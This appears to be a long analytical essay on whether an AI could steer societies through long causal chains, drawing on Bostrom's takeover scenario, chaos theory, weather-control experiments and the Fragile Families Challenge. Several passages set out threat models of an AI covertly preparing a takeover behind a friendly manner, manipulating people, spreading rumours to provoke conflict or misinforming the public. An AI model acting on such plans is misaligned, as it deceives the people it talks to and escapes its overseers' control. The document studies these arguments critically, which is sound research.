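# Can an AI Become Decisively Superhuman at Social Problems by Reasoning from Quantifiable Information Alone?

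## The question and the two opposing arguments

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much power intelligence alone would give a machine over human societies. Some think a sufficiently capable system could start a civil war, a pandemic or another large social event through small acts whose consequences no human could follow. Others reply that societies are too unpredictable for anyone to steer, that much of the required knowledge is unwritten, and that no outsider can compute an agreement on other people's behalf. If the first group is right, keeping a powerful AI away from weapons, money and machinery would not be enough to make it safe as long as it could still talk to people.

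### Terms

"Decisively superhuman" here means so much better than the best humans that they cannot effectively compete, even with ordinary AI tools. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a different threshold in his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), proposes that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

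They chose an old date because better tools keep raising what humans can do. Humans could even match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. Fixing the date solves that problem, but it also denies the humans AI. A system might outdo ten thousand analysts with 2010 tools yet have little advantage over a hundred using a current language model (an AI system trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions). For social problems, comparing the system with humans who use such tools seems right, since anyone trying to stop a war engineered by a machine would have them too. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that humans with AI advisers could keep up.

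A social problem is a task whose outcome depends on what many people choose to do, such as preventing a war or reaching a pay settlement. Proving a theorem is not a social problem, however hard it may be, because nobody's choices can make the theorem false. A pandemic is partly a social problem, because biology determines what the virus can do, but its spread depends heavily on how people behave.

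Quantifiable information is anything people can record as data and feed to a model, including text. Language models learn from memoirs, court transcripts, sermons, treaties and decades of online quarrels, which describe things like grudges and promises that are rarely recorded as figures. The objection that an AI has "only numbers" therefore fails against present systems. The remaining objection is that people know some things only through practice, trust or taking part, such as how much influence a particular elder has in a particular village.

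A system that acts, watches how people respond and logs the result is a borderline case. It falls within the question because it still uses recorded data. But the more dramatic versions of the argument are about plans worked out entirely in advance, which this system does not make.

### The long-chain argument

Set out as premises, the argument that an AI could start a chosen catastrophe through a long chain of consequences runs as follows.

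1. Society is sensitive to small inputs. A remark, a rumour or a late payment can sometimes lead to a very large event.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could learn which inputs lead to which events.
3. The AI could make those inputs, by talking to people if by no other means.
4. So the AI could bring about large events of its own choosing, such as a civil war or a pandemic, and humans would not see the connection in time to stop it.

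Premise 1 is easy to grant, but it works against premise 2. If one remark can tip a country into war, so can thousands of other remarks that people make in the same week, and any of them may cancel the effect of the first. To use this sensitivity, an AI would have to know about the other inputs as well as its own.

The argument has circulated mostly by word of mouth, as a story about an AI in a "box", cut off from the world except for conversation with one person. The AI says something that slightly changes the tone of voice in which this person speaks to the next person they meet. This starts a sequence of events that no human could understand, which ends with factories that build at the scale of molecules and an AI with the power to kill everyone. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, argues that chaos theory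 makes such a plan ridiculous, because some step in it will depend on something that no intelligence can predict. Heninger and Johnson had found no written example of the story, and they say that few people's worries about AI rest on it, so refuting it should not by itself reassure anyone very much.

Bostrom's version is more careful. The sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* lists six superpowers that would matter to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Two of these bear directly on social problems. Strategizing would help the AI achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation would help it win support and get people to do what it wants. In the accompanying takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret with a robust long-term plan and a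 friendly manner, and acts openly only at the end. Because a robust plan doesn't need every step to succeed, Bostrom can make the claim about power without relying on a tone of voice.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes the explicit premise that a superintelligence in its early, self-improving stage has the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged the underlying inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom attributes humanity's spectacular gain in power to a fairly small increase in brain size, but Davis pointed out that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such gain. He suggested that a supercomputer may be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse,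 which has a far smaller brain but is not under the elephant's control.

One sceptic in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022) similarly argued that a single superintelligent actor could never defeat humanity, because human intelligence has not grown in ten thousand years and humans became powerful by organising themselves in large groups. The assumption of a single actor may be out of date. Genewein and colleagues expect that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies that share what they learn, which would be an organisation of sorts. But it would be an organisation of machines, and changing a human society would still require humans to go along, knowingly or not.

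Bostrom argues that an AI without social skill might build that skill for itself if it is very good at AI research. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines will *always* lack social skill. But the AI would need information to learn the skill from, and the opposing side doubts that this information exists.

### The opposing view

The opposing view contains three separate claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

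- **Prediction.** Nobody can predict large social events well enough to aim at them.
- **Knowledge.** The data do not contain what a planner would need to know.
- **Participation.** Coordination works only if people take part in it willingly.

The plainest statements of the first two come from the same 2022 collection of interviews. Its compiler interviewed 22 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. All of them doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought that the movement overrated AI safety. A quarter worked professionally with AI and more than half did not work with it at all, so these are mostly the views of interested outsiders.

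One interviewee said that forecasters can predict the weather a day or two ahead, but that weather is only a "first-order" chaotic system, while human society is a "second-order" one. The distinction usually means that forecasts don't affect the weather, but people hear forecasts and change what they do. Another interviewee held that fundamentally unpredictable factors dominate real-world outcomes, which limits how useful intelligence can be. Neither specified a time horizon or the events they meant, so the claim is hard to test. Elections, bank runs and revolutions may differ considerably in how far ahead anyone can predict them.

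An interviewee made the claim about knowledge while discussing training. AI systems get good at a task through millions or billions of attempts, the interviewee said, and nobody can simulate the deception of real people for them to practice on, because that would mean simulating human minds. This argument is now weaker for conversation, since developers train language models partly on people's reactions to their replies. It is stronger for large events such as national elections, which a program cannot replay for practice as it can a board game. Genewein and colleagues list economies and societies among the systems that may be impossible to simulate precisely enough, so that experiments on them would have to run in real time.

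AI Impacts adds a reason why humans might keep an advantage at social problems. The best known way to predict another person is to put one's own brain into a similar state and see what one would do. Humans can do this because they are built alike, and a model with a very different structure might do it worse. It is unclear how much weight this deserves, because a language model has been trained on a great many written reports of what people did and felt, and may be able to predict people fairly well from those.

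The claim about participation has a less direct source. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes a project in which Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022. One of them, an anonymous computational neuroscientist, appears in *Interview with cvgig* (2022). Gates asked whether a highly intelligent system, such as an AI running a company, would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended. The neuroscientist agreed that it would, and added that such a system needs an objective function, a precise statement of what it should maximise. The neuroscientist thought it "very dubious" that a society or even a corporation could agree on one, and argued that to give people what they want, the system would have to be a person or control people completely.

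Gates's question was about the design of AI, but extending the remark to social problems seems reasonable. Settling a dispute partly involves finding out what the parties will accept, and they may not know until they have argued it through. A settlement also needs legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that a decision binds them because of how it was made. This argument counts against an AI that tries to settle a society's disputes for it, but not at all against one that tries to provoke them.

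Some people also doubt that an AI of the required ability will exist, and this doubt often gets mixed up with these three. For example, in Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought human-level AI was still many breakthroughs away. Neither the long-chain argument nor the reply to it comes up in the conversation. Littman also warned against treating intelligence as a physical quantity and assuming that more computation must yield more of whatever makes intelligence powerful.

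Much of the pessimism about AI progress is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues can point to an AI-made proof about the equations of fluid flow, and to a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate into another programming language in under two weeks. Littman's warning about extrapolation may still apply to social problems, because a computer can immediately check a proof or test a program and let the system try again, but there is no comparable check for a peace plan. More recently, in *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Canadian research institute Amii, Littman said that people are in charge and programs are not. That describes who holds authority today, but leaves open what a program could persuade those people to do.

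### What "hard to predict" means

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the boxed-AI story. In the story, humans cannot stop the chain of events because it is hard to predict, but it is unclear whether only humans would find it hard to predict or the AI would too.

If nobody can predict the chain of events, the AI cannot predict it either. It might say a sentence that leads to a war, but it could not have known that the war would follow. If only humans cannot predict the chain, the AI could in principle choose the sentence in order to cause the war, but then its advocates need some evidence that machines can forecast social events far better than people do. The story is persuasive because it shifts between these two meanings of "unpredictable", so that the AI can foresee events that the humans cannot.

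That combination is possible. AI Impacts illustrates the range of cases with three games. Most people learn as children to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no intelligence could play it better. Machines have been ahead of the best humans at chess since 1997. Nobody, human or machine, can plan a pinball game past a few bounces. The long-chain argument works if starting a civil war is like chess, but not if it is like pinball. Calling the task "hard" doesn't settle which it is, because the word fits both.

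Suppose a plan has twenty successive steps, and the planner foresees each one correctly 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects course, the whole plan works about once in a hundred attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). At 95% accuracy per step, it works more than one time in three (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A forecaster who is only moderately better at each step could therefore be much better at long plans, which supports premise 2. With fifty steps, however, even 95% accuracy gives a success rate of about 8%.

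The planner could also adjust its actions as events unfold. AI Impacts notes that weather is partly controllable despite being chaotic, for example by seeding clouds, as long as whoever does it adjusts to new observations every day. An AI that kept making corrections would need much less foresight than one that spoke a single sentence and waited, but it would have to act repeatedly through people who might notice. Feedback therefore makes the chosen event more achievable but weakens the other half of the conclusion, that humans would see nothing until too late.

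### Aimed and unaimed effects

An aimed effect is a large effect that a system chose in advance and brought about on purpose. An unaimed effect is one that the system merely helped to cause, though it can do just as much harm. Only aimed effects would show that an AI is decisively superhuman at social problems, because things without intelligence, such as droughts, also help to cause wars.

Some researchers worry more about the second kind. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), the machine-learning researcher said the main concern was AI that connects with existing power structures and systematically misinforms everyone. Even if nobody planned any of this, people might vote for their own destruction because they had become convinced it was right, and by the time they noticed, turning the systems off could be economically ruinous.

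Duvenaud also complicated the argument about prediction by saying that a society, like other systems that change over time, will eventually end up in one "basin of attraction" or another. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom whatever route it takes, so an observer can know where it will stop without being able to trace its path. If societies have such resting places (Duvenaud thinks North Korea's regime is a surprisingly stable one), an AI might aim for one without foreseeing the steps. That would be a different skill from the one in the boxed-AI story, and probably a more plausible one. But it would limit the AI to the few outcomes that are stable by themselves, rather than any event it chose.

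Cooperation is also generally easier to break than to build. A ceasefire usually needs every armed group to hold its fire, and one group can end it. Someone who wants disorder can accept many different results, but someone who wants a working agreement needs one of the few that all parties will keep. Nearly all the examples people give for the long-chain argument are destructive, which may be part of why they sound credible. An AI could be very good at wrecking agreements and no better than a competent diplomat at making them. Even among destructive aims, raising the odds of unrest somewhere is much easier than causing a particular war in a particular year.

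### The links and the cases

General arguments do not take the question much further than this. Genewein and colleagues accept that incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement fundamentally limit what a superintelligence could predict and control, but they add that these limits do not readily show whether any particular ability is possible. Determining that requires separate evidence about predicting, influencing, planning and coordinating, and nine cases provide some.

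| Case | Link | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball and the weather | Predicting | Whether some forecasts are beyond any intelligence |
| The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in forecasting how children's lives turn out | Predicting | Whether rich data make individual lives predictable |
| Forecasting civil wars | Predicting | How well models, experts and AI systems foresee large events |
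| COVID-19 | Predicting and planning | Forecasts that change behaviour, and choices that data leave open |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Influencing | Large effects without any aim |
| Persuasion contests | Influencing | Whether AI changes minds better than expert humans |
| Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Coordinating | Whether calculation alone teaches cooperation with people |
| An AI chief executive against a human with AI advisers | Planning | Whether greater intelligence wins over long periods |
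| The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups who disagree | Coordinating | Whether a machine can compute an agreement |

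## Pinball and the weather: what chaos does and does not rule out

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different results. This can happen even when the rules are simple and involve no chance. Chaos matters to the long-chain argument because it limits every forecaster, however intelligent. Pinball illustrates this limit with a little school geometry.

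### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 calculation for AI Impacts uses a greatly simplified pinball machine, with three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between the disks, L, are 5 cm wide. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror. The player tries to keep it bouncing among them for as long as possible.

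Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is round, the ball hits a part of the surface that is tilted slightly differently, by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², to 2.4 cm or more. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk may miss it. Better instruments cannot remove the starting error, because in quantum mechanics fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

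The same reasoning gives a general formula for the prediction horizon, the time beyond which a detailed forecast is no better than an average of past outcomes:

horizon = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / growth rate.

In pinball, an error grows fivefold with each bounce (a growth rate of ln 5, or about 1.6), and the tolerable error is about 2 cm. A player who can aim to within a hundredth of a millimetre can foresee fewer than five bounces. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about four more (ln 1,000 / ln 5). *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes such returns to precision as logarithmic. Barak and Edelman's case for human executives with AI advisers relies on a similar idea about long-term goals.

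A machine could still do somewhat better than a person. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with finer cameras might predict the ball better after eight bounces, but could not predict the thirteenth. Some people are also much better at pinball than others. Professional players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the parts of the board where nobody can predict its path.

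### How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Weather is the standard real example of chaos. In 1957, according to a history from the American Institute of Physics, one expert described an "effective time barrier" to detailed forecasts, because disturbances too small to observe can grow into large weather systems within days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later studies put the limit slightly higher, at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill up to about day 23.

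The formula may even overstate how far ahead weather can be forecast. It assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere small errors are thought to grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from large storms to the whole weather map, two days from small storms to large ones, one day from individual clouds to small storms, and so on, halving at each smaller scale. However small the initial error, it would reach the whole map within eight days (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ...). These numbers are invented, but this is why many meteorologists believe that forecasts have a fixed limit that no improvement in measurement could extend.

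Recent work with AI models has cast some doubt on that belief. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of reconstructed weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast. The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the method never failed. In 61 cases that they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful, by the usual standard, until day 27.5.

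Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses data on the weather of the following weeks. At most, the experiment shows that a good 30-day forecast is possible from some starting states. Even this is doubtful, because the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62% but reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, by only 21%. Part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

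Vonich and Hakim gave a further reason for doubt in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026). They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Allowing a separate adjustment for each day raised the reduction to 87%. If changing the model works about as well as correcting the starting state, the earlier success may have come partly from fitting the forecast to the known weather, and they are now less sure that the 30-day result points to a longer natural limit.

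AI models are also poorly suited to measuring this limit. They largely miss the fast growth of very small errors, so they may be easier to predict than the atmosphere itself. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps had useful skill for 9.3 days but lacked the fast error growth. The version with one-hour steps came much closer to reproducing that growth, but was useful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) reports that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the early growth of tiny errors.

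So the two-week limit still looks roughly right for detailed forecasts made in advance, though it may be a little too low for large-scale patterns. Researchers also once estimated that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models use about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a nearly identical weather map, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think a major reason for the models' accuracy is that they ignore the smallest motions. The failure of that estimate is a reason for caution about claiming that no dataset could ever be large enough to forecast social events. However, the AI models have improved forecasts within the two-week horizon but have not clearly extended it.

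Beyond the prediction horizon, a forecaster can often still predict averages, such as how many storms a typical September brings. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably. Even when the average is predictable, a planner could not use it to work out which act today will cause a storm on a chosen date.

### Steering without seeing far ahead

In a chaotic system, a small push can grow into a large change, just as a small error can. Someone who keeps watching the system and pushing it needs to predict only as far ahead as the next push. For this reason, one commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* called chaotic systems "steerable systems".

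The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather. *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), on the mathematics blog ThatsMaths, reports that he listed weather modification as a possible outcome when he applied for funding for the first computer forecasts, which ran in 1950. The best-known statement of his hope is "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* explains that the words are those of the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk von Neumann gave around 1950.

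In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, however, von Neumann had much larger interventions in mind, such as spreading coloured matter over ice fields so that they would reflect less sunlight and melt. His version of control still depended on prediction, because he thought the main difficulty would be predicting the effects in detail. He expected science to overcome that difficulty soon.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that needs much less prediction. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles. The system could repeat any of these cycles forever if nothing disturbed it, but the slightest disturbance drives it away.

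1. Record one measurable quantity over time, and use its present and past values to reconstruct the state of the system. Nobody needs to know the underlying equations.
2. Look for states to which the system almost returns after one or more circuits. These reveal the unstable cycles.
3. Choose the cycle that gives the best performance.
4. Measure how quickly the system moves away from this cycle, and how far the cycle shifts when someone slightly changes an adjustable setting, such as a voltage.
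5. Wait until the system happens to wander close to the cycle.
6. On every circuit from then on, measure the state again and change the setting just enough for the system's own motion to carry it back toward the cycle.

The size of the push in the last step follows from a short formula. Let x be the system's distance from the cycle in the direction in which errors grow, a the factor by which they grow on each circuit, and g the distance the cycle moves when the setting changes by one unit. The right change in the setting is then

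p = a × x / ((a − 1) × g).

If errors grow fivefold per circuit, as in pinball, and g is 1, the change is 1.25 times the present error. An operator who reacts one circuit late needs a push five times as large. If the setting doesn't allow a push that large, the system escapes and the operator has to wait for it to come back.

That wait can be long. Ott and colleagues calculated that halving the largest permitted push more than doubles the average wait. Random noise can also knock the system off the cycle, and the wait then starts again. But the method worked in their numerical test, and by the end of 1990 experimenters had used it to control a physical system and switch it between cycles at will.

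Ott and colleagues concluded that chaos can be a great advantage, because small pushes have little effect on a system that is not chaotic. But the operator can select only from cycles the system already contains, and cannot decide when the system will come near one. In the long-chain argument, an AI has much more freedom than this, because it is supposed to choose the event itself.

Planners can also avoid the problem altogether. Rapid vibration can hold upright a double pendulum, a common classroom example of chaos. People cope with unpredictable weather by building houses that withstand most of it. People carry out long plans despite chaos, so chaos does not make planning impossible, and it does not by itself prevent an AI from being very powerful. It does rule out plans that depend on the exact course of a chaotic process beyond its prediction horizon, but a capable planner would try to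 avoid those.

### Nudging simulated storms

Attempts to control real storms have achieved little. From 1962 to 1981, aircraft in the American Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide, but researchers could not establish a robust effect. A Japanese research programme now aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

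Most of the recent progress has been in simulations, and many of the older ones gave the controller an unfair advantage. They implicitly assumed that the controller could know the state of the atmosphere arbitrarily far into the future, as *Exploring the feasibility of typhoon control through collaboration between meteorologists and control* (Osaka University, 2026) explains. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and a colleague proposed a fairer test, in which one simulation stands in for nature and the controller sees only imperfect measurements of it. The controller must use those measurements to make its own forecasts, then choose a small change and observe the result. Miyoshi told Meteorological Technology International that this could eventually lead to technology for preventing or weakening extreme storms.

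Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied this kind of test to a simulated tropical cyclone. They did not program their controller with a theory of how cyclones work. It could intervene once an hour for 72 hours. Each hour, it took new measurements, ran 100 slightly different forecasts for the next hour, and worked out where removing some water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm. The most useful places were about 250 km from the storm's centre and moved around it over time.

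The storm weakened, with its central pressure rising by about 3 hectopascals and its maximum wind speed falling by around 5 metres per second (University of Tokyo, 2026). The area treated at any one time could be below 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean had called for around 100,000. But the controller failed when the researchers limited it to the very smallest interventions. Even the successful interventions would require cutting evaporation from the sea by perhaps a quarter to a half, in places that change from hour to hour. The university cautions that the results do not show that anyone can modify a real typhoon.

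The experiment makes it fairly clear that this sort of control needs an excellent model, detailed measurements and repeated interventions. The controller had all three. Its forecasts came from the same program that produced the "nature" it was trying to change, and it had hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point. A real controller would have a worse model and patchier measurements, and would have to send ships or aircraft to the right place within the hour.

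AI forecasting models might at least speed up the search for good nudges. *Guided Diffusion Sampling* searches with these models instead of slower physics-based ones. But if these models miss the rapid growth of small disturbances, a nudge that works in the model might do something else in the atmosphere. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which would divert dangerous weather with small, well-timed pushes. The paper tests the idea only in a toy model and acknowledges that computing the best time, place and size for a push in a full model of the atmosphere is impractical.

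### Fixed plans and corrected plans

Feedback can make a plan much more likely to succeed even if the planner gets no better at prediction. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which works 70% of the time. If the planner fixes everything in advance and gets one try at each step, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the planner can see whether a step has worked and can try it up to three times, the step fails only if all three tries fail. Each step then succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and the whole plan about 76% of the time (0.973¹⁰).

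The second figure holds only if one failure does not make the next more likely, which is often false when the steps involve people. Someone who has turned down one odd request may be suspicious of another. If each retry has only half the original chance of working, the plan's success rate falls from 76% to about 26%. Retries also give people more to notice, because a successful run with up to three equally good tries per step takes between 13 and 14 acts on average.

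The boxed-AI story assumes a fixed plan, the kind most vulnerable to chaos. If the person who spoke with the AI returns the next day and reports what happened, the AI gets some late, secondhand feedback, but it still has only one person to act through. An AI that talks with thousands of people every day, reads the news and can change its approach is in a much stronger position, and the pinball calculation does not show that it would fail. Bostrom's takeover scenario, with its robust plan and long preparation, is closer to this case.

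People, unlike a cyclone, may try to undo what a controller does to them. Suppose an AI spreads a rumour to set two villages against each other. A local leader who hears it can telephone the other village the same evening and deny it, even without knowing that the AI has a plan. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued more generally that others with much less intelligence can offset an intervention if they observe and respond faster, unless the intervention disables them. This may be a better defence than unpredictability, but it depends on people who are present, trusted and quick, and there may be few of them in a country already close to war.

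### Whether societies are chaotic

A system is chaotic in the strict sense if it follows definite rules, its state stays within bounds, and nearby states separate exponentially at a rate that can in principle be measured. Researchers can check this for a ball bouncing among three disks and for equations that describe the atmosphere. They cannot check it for a society, because they have no agreed equations, no complete measurement of its state, and no way to rerun a year with one remark changed. They therefore have no growth rate to put into the horizon formula. People who call a society chaotic usually mean only that it is complicated and often surprising.

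AI Impacts thinks markets are probably somewhat chaotic, but suggests that "anti-inductive" describes them better, because traders look for patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. Single neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, but they can also behave in regular ways, and nobody knows how much the chaos in a brain affects what a person does. Plenty of human behaviour is easy to predict, and most employees will come to work on Monday regardless of the tone of voice someone used with them on Friday.

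Institutions often absorb small disturbances in a similar way. A rude remark at a border post usually leads to nothing more than a complaint. But during a standoff between two armed crowds, a single shot may matter a great deal. A society is probably sensitive in some places and at some moments, and quite stable in others. Nature adds some unpredictability too, since storms can ruin harvests and delay armies. None of this establishes how far ahead anyone can predict a war. Finding that out requires a record of actual forecasts, such as those that exist for civil wars.

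Suppose, though, that societies are as sensitive as the long-chain argument requires, so that even a random nudge could change which wars take place. A weather experiment illustrates this. Vonich and Hakim ran 20 pairs of GraphCast forecasts, with the two forecasts in each pair differing only by a little random noise at the start. From about the third day, the difference between them doubled roughly every day, until they were no more alike than the weather on two unrelated dates. The noise changed every storm on the map, but nobody chose the new storms, and there was no reason to expect more or fewer of them.

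An AI's remark could change history in the same way. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of civil war in any given year. The remark might lead to a war in 2041 that would otherwise never have happened, or prevent one that would have broken out in 2038. But if the AI cannot tell these cases apart beforehand, its best estimate is 2% a year whether it makes this remark, makes a different one or says nothing, so any war that followed from the remark would be an unaimed effect.

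## The Fragile Families Challenge: predicting individual lives from rich data

A plan that relies on particular people requires predicting what they will do. The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. Its methods are now old, but researchers have since attempted similar predictions with far more data and with language models.

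### How the contest worked

The contest used data from an existing study of families whose children were born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had also visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and, by age 9, interviewed the children and their teachers. The resulting dataset had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

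Participants had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades, perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, a parent had lost a job, or a parent had joined a training programme. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and used another eighth to give instant feedback on submissions. They kept the remaining 1,591 families for final scoring, according to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the preprint of a follow-up study. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

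The score was R², which compares a model's errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error from guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Matthew Salganik, the sociologist who led the project, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview for the *Harvard Data Science Review* that the best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

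The organisers also prepared a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark. Thousands of extra variables and the machine learning of the day therefore added little to what a sociologist could do with ordinary statistics.

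But a low R² does not always make a forecast useless. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying* reports that only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, and warns that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes. If a model correctly identifies the 10% of families with a 20% risk of eviction, and the rest have a risk of about 4%, its R² is only about 0.04. A charity could still use the model to decide where to send help, even though it can't predict which particular families will be evicted.

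### Luck or missing information

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, offered two explanations to Princeton's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over the six years between the last data and the outcomes. Others suspected that the methods or the sample were at fault. Salganik doubted that one more variable would make a huge difference, but he did not know whether 4,000 families was a lot or a little.

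Greater intelligence will not help a future AI much if luck is the main reason the predictions were poor, but a better-informed system might do far better if the data or methods were inadequate.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two possibilities by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

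prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

Suppose four children gave the same answers to every question, and their later grade averages are 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their true average is 3.0, but a model trained on too few similar children predicts 2.6 for all of them. The average squared error is 0.785. Of this, 0.16 is learning error, the square of the 0.4 gap between 2.6 and 3.0, which data from more families or a better method could remove. The other 0.625 would remain even if the model predicted 3.0.

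The term "irreducible" is a little misleading, because the error is irreducible only for a fixed set of variables. If one more question separated the two weaker students from the two stronger ones, the irreducible error would fall from 0.625 to about 0.06. But each group would then contain only half as many children to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 questions had only two possible answers, there would be far more combinations of answers than people who have ever lived. Adding variables can therefore reduce the irreducible error while increasing the error that comes from having too few children to learn from.

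### Children the models got wrong

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted.

One girl, given the pseudonym Bella, had a stable early childhood. After the age 9 survey, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the one term measured, he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended this arrangement and his grades recovered. No survey at age 9, however thorough, could have recorded either event.

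Other surprises had causes that a survey could have captured. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At age 9 she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available and did not convey how badly they fought.

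These stories make both explanations plausible, but they cannot show how much of the error each accounts for. Someone who knows how a life turned out can also easily find a turning point in it. The researchers partly guarded against this by having each conversation led by an interviewer who did not know the child's grades. They found no small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

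The contest might have happened to pick six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested this on 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. On the five outcomes also used in the contest, their models did about as well as the winning entries.

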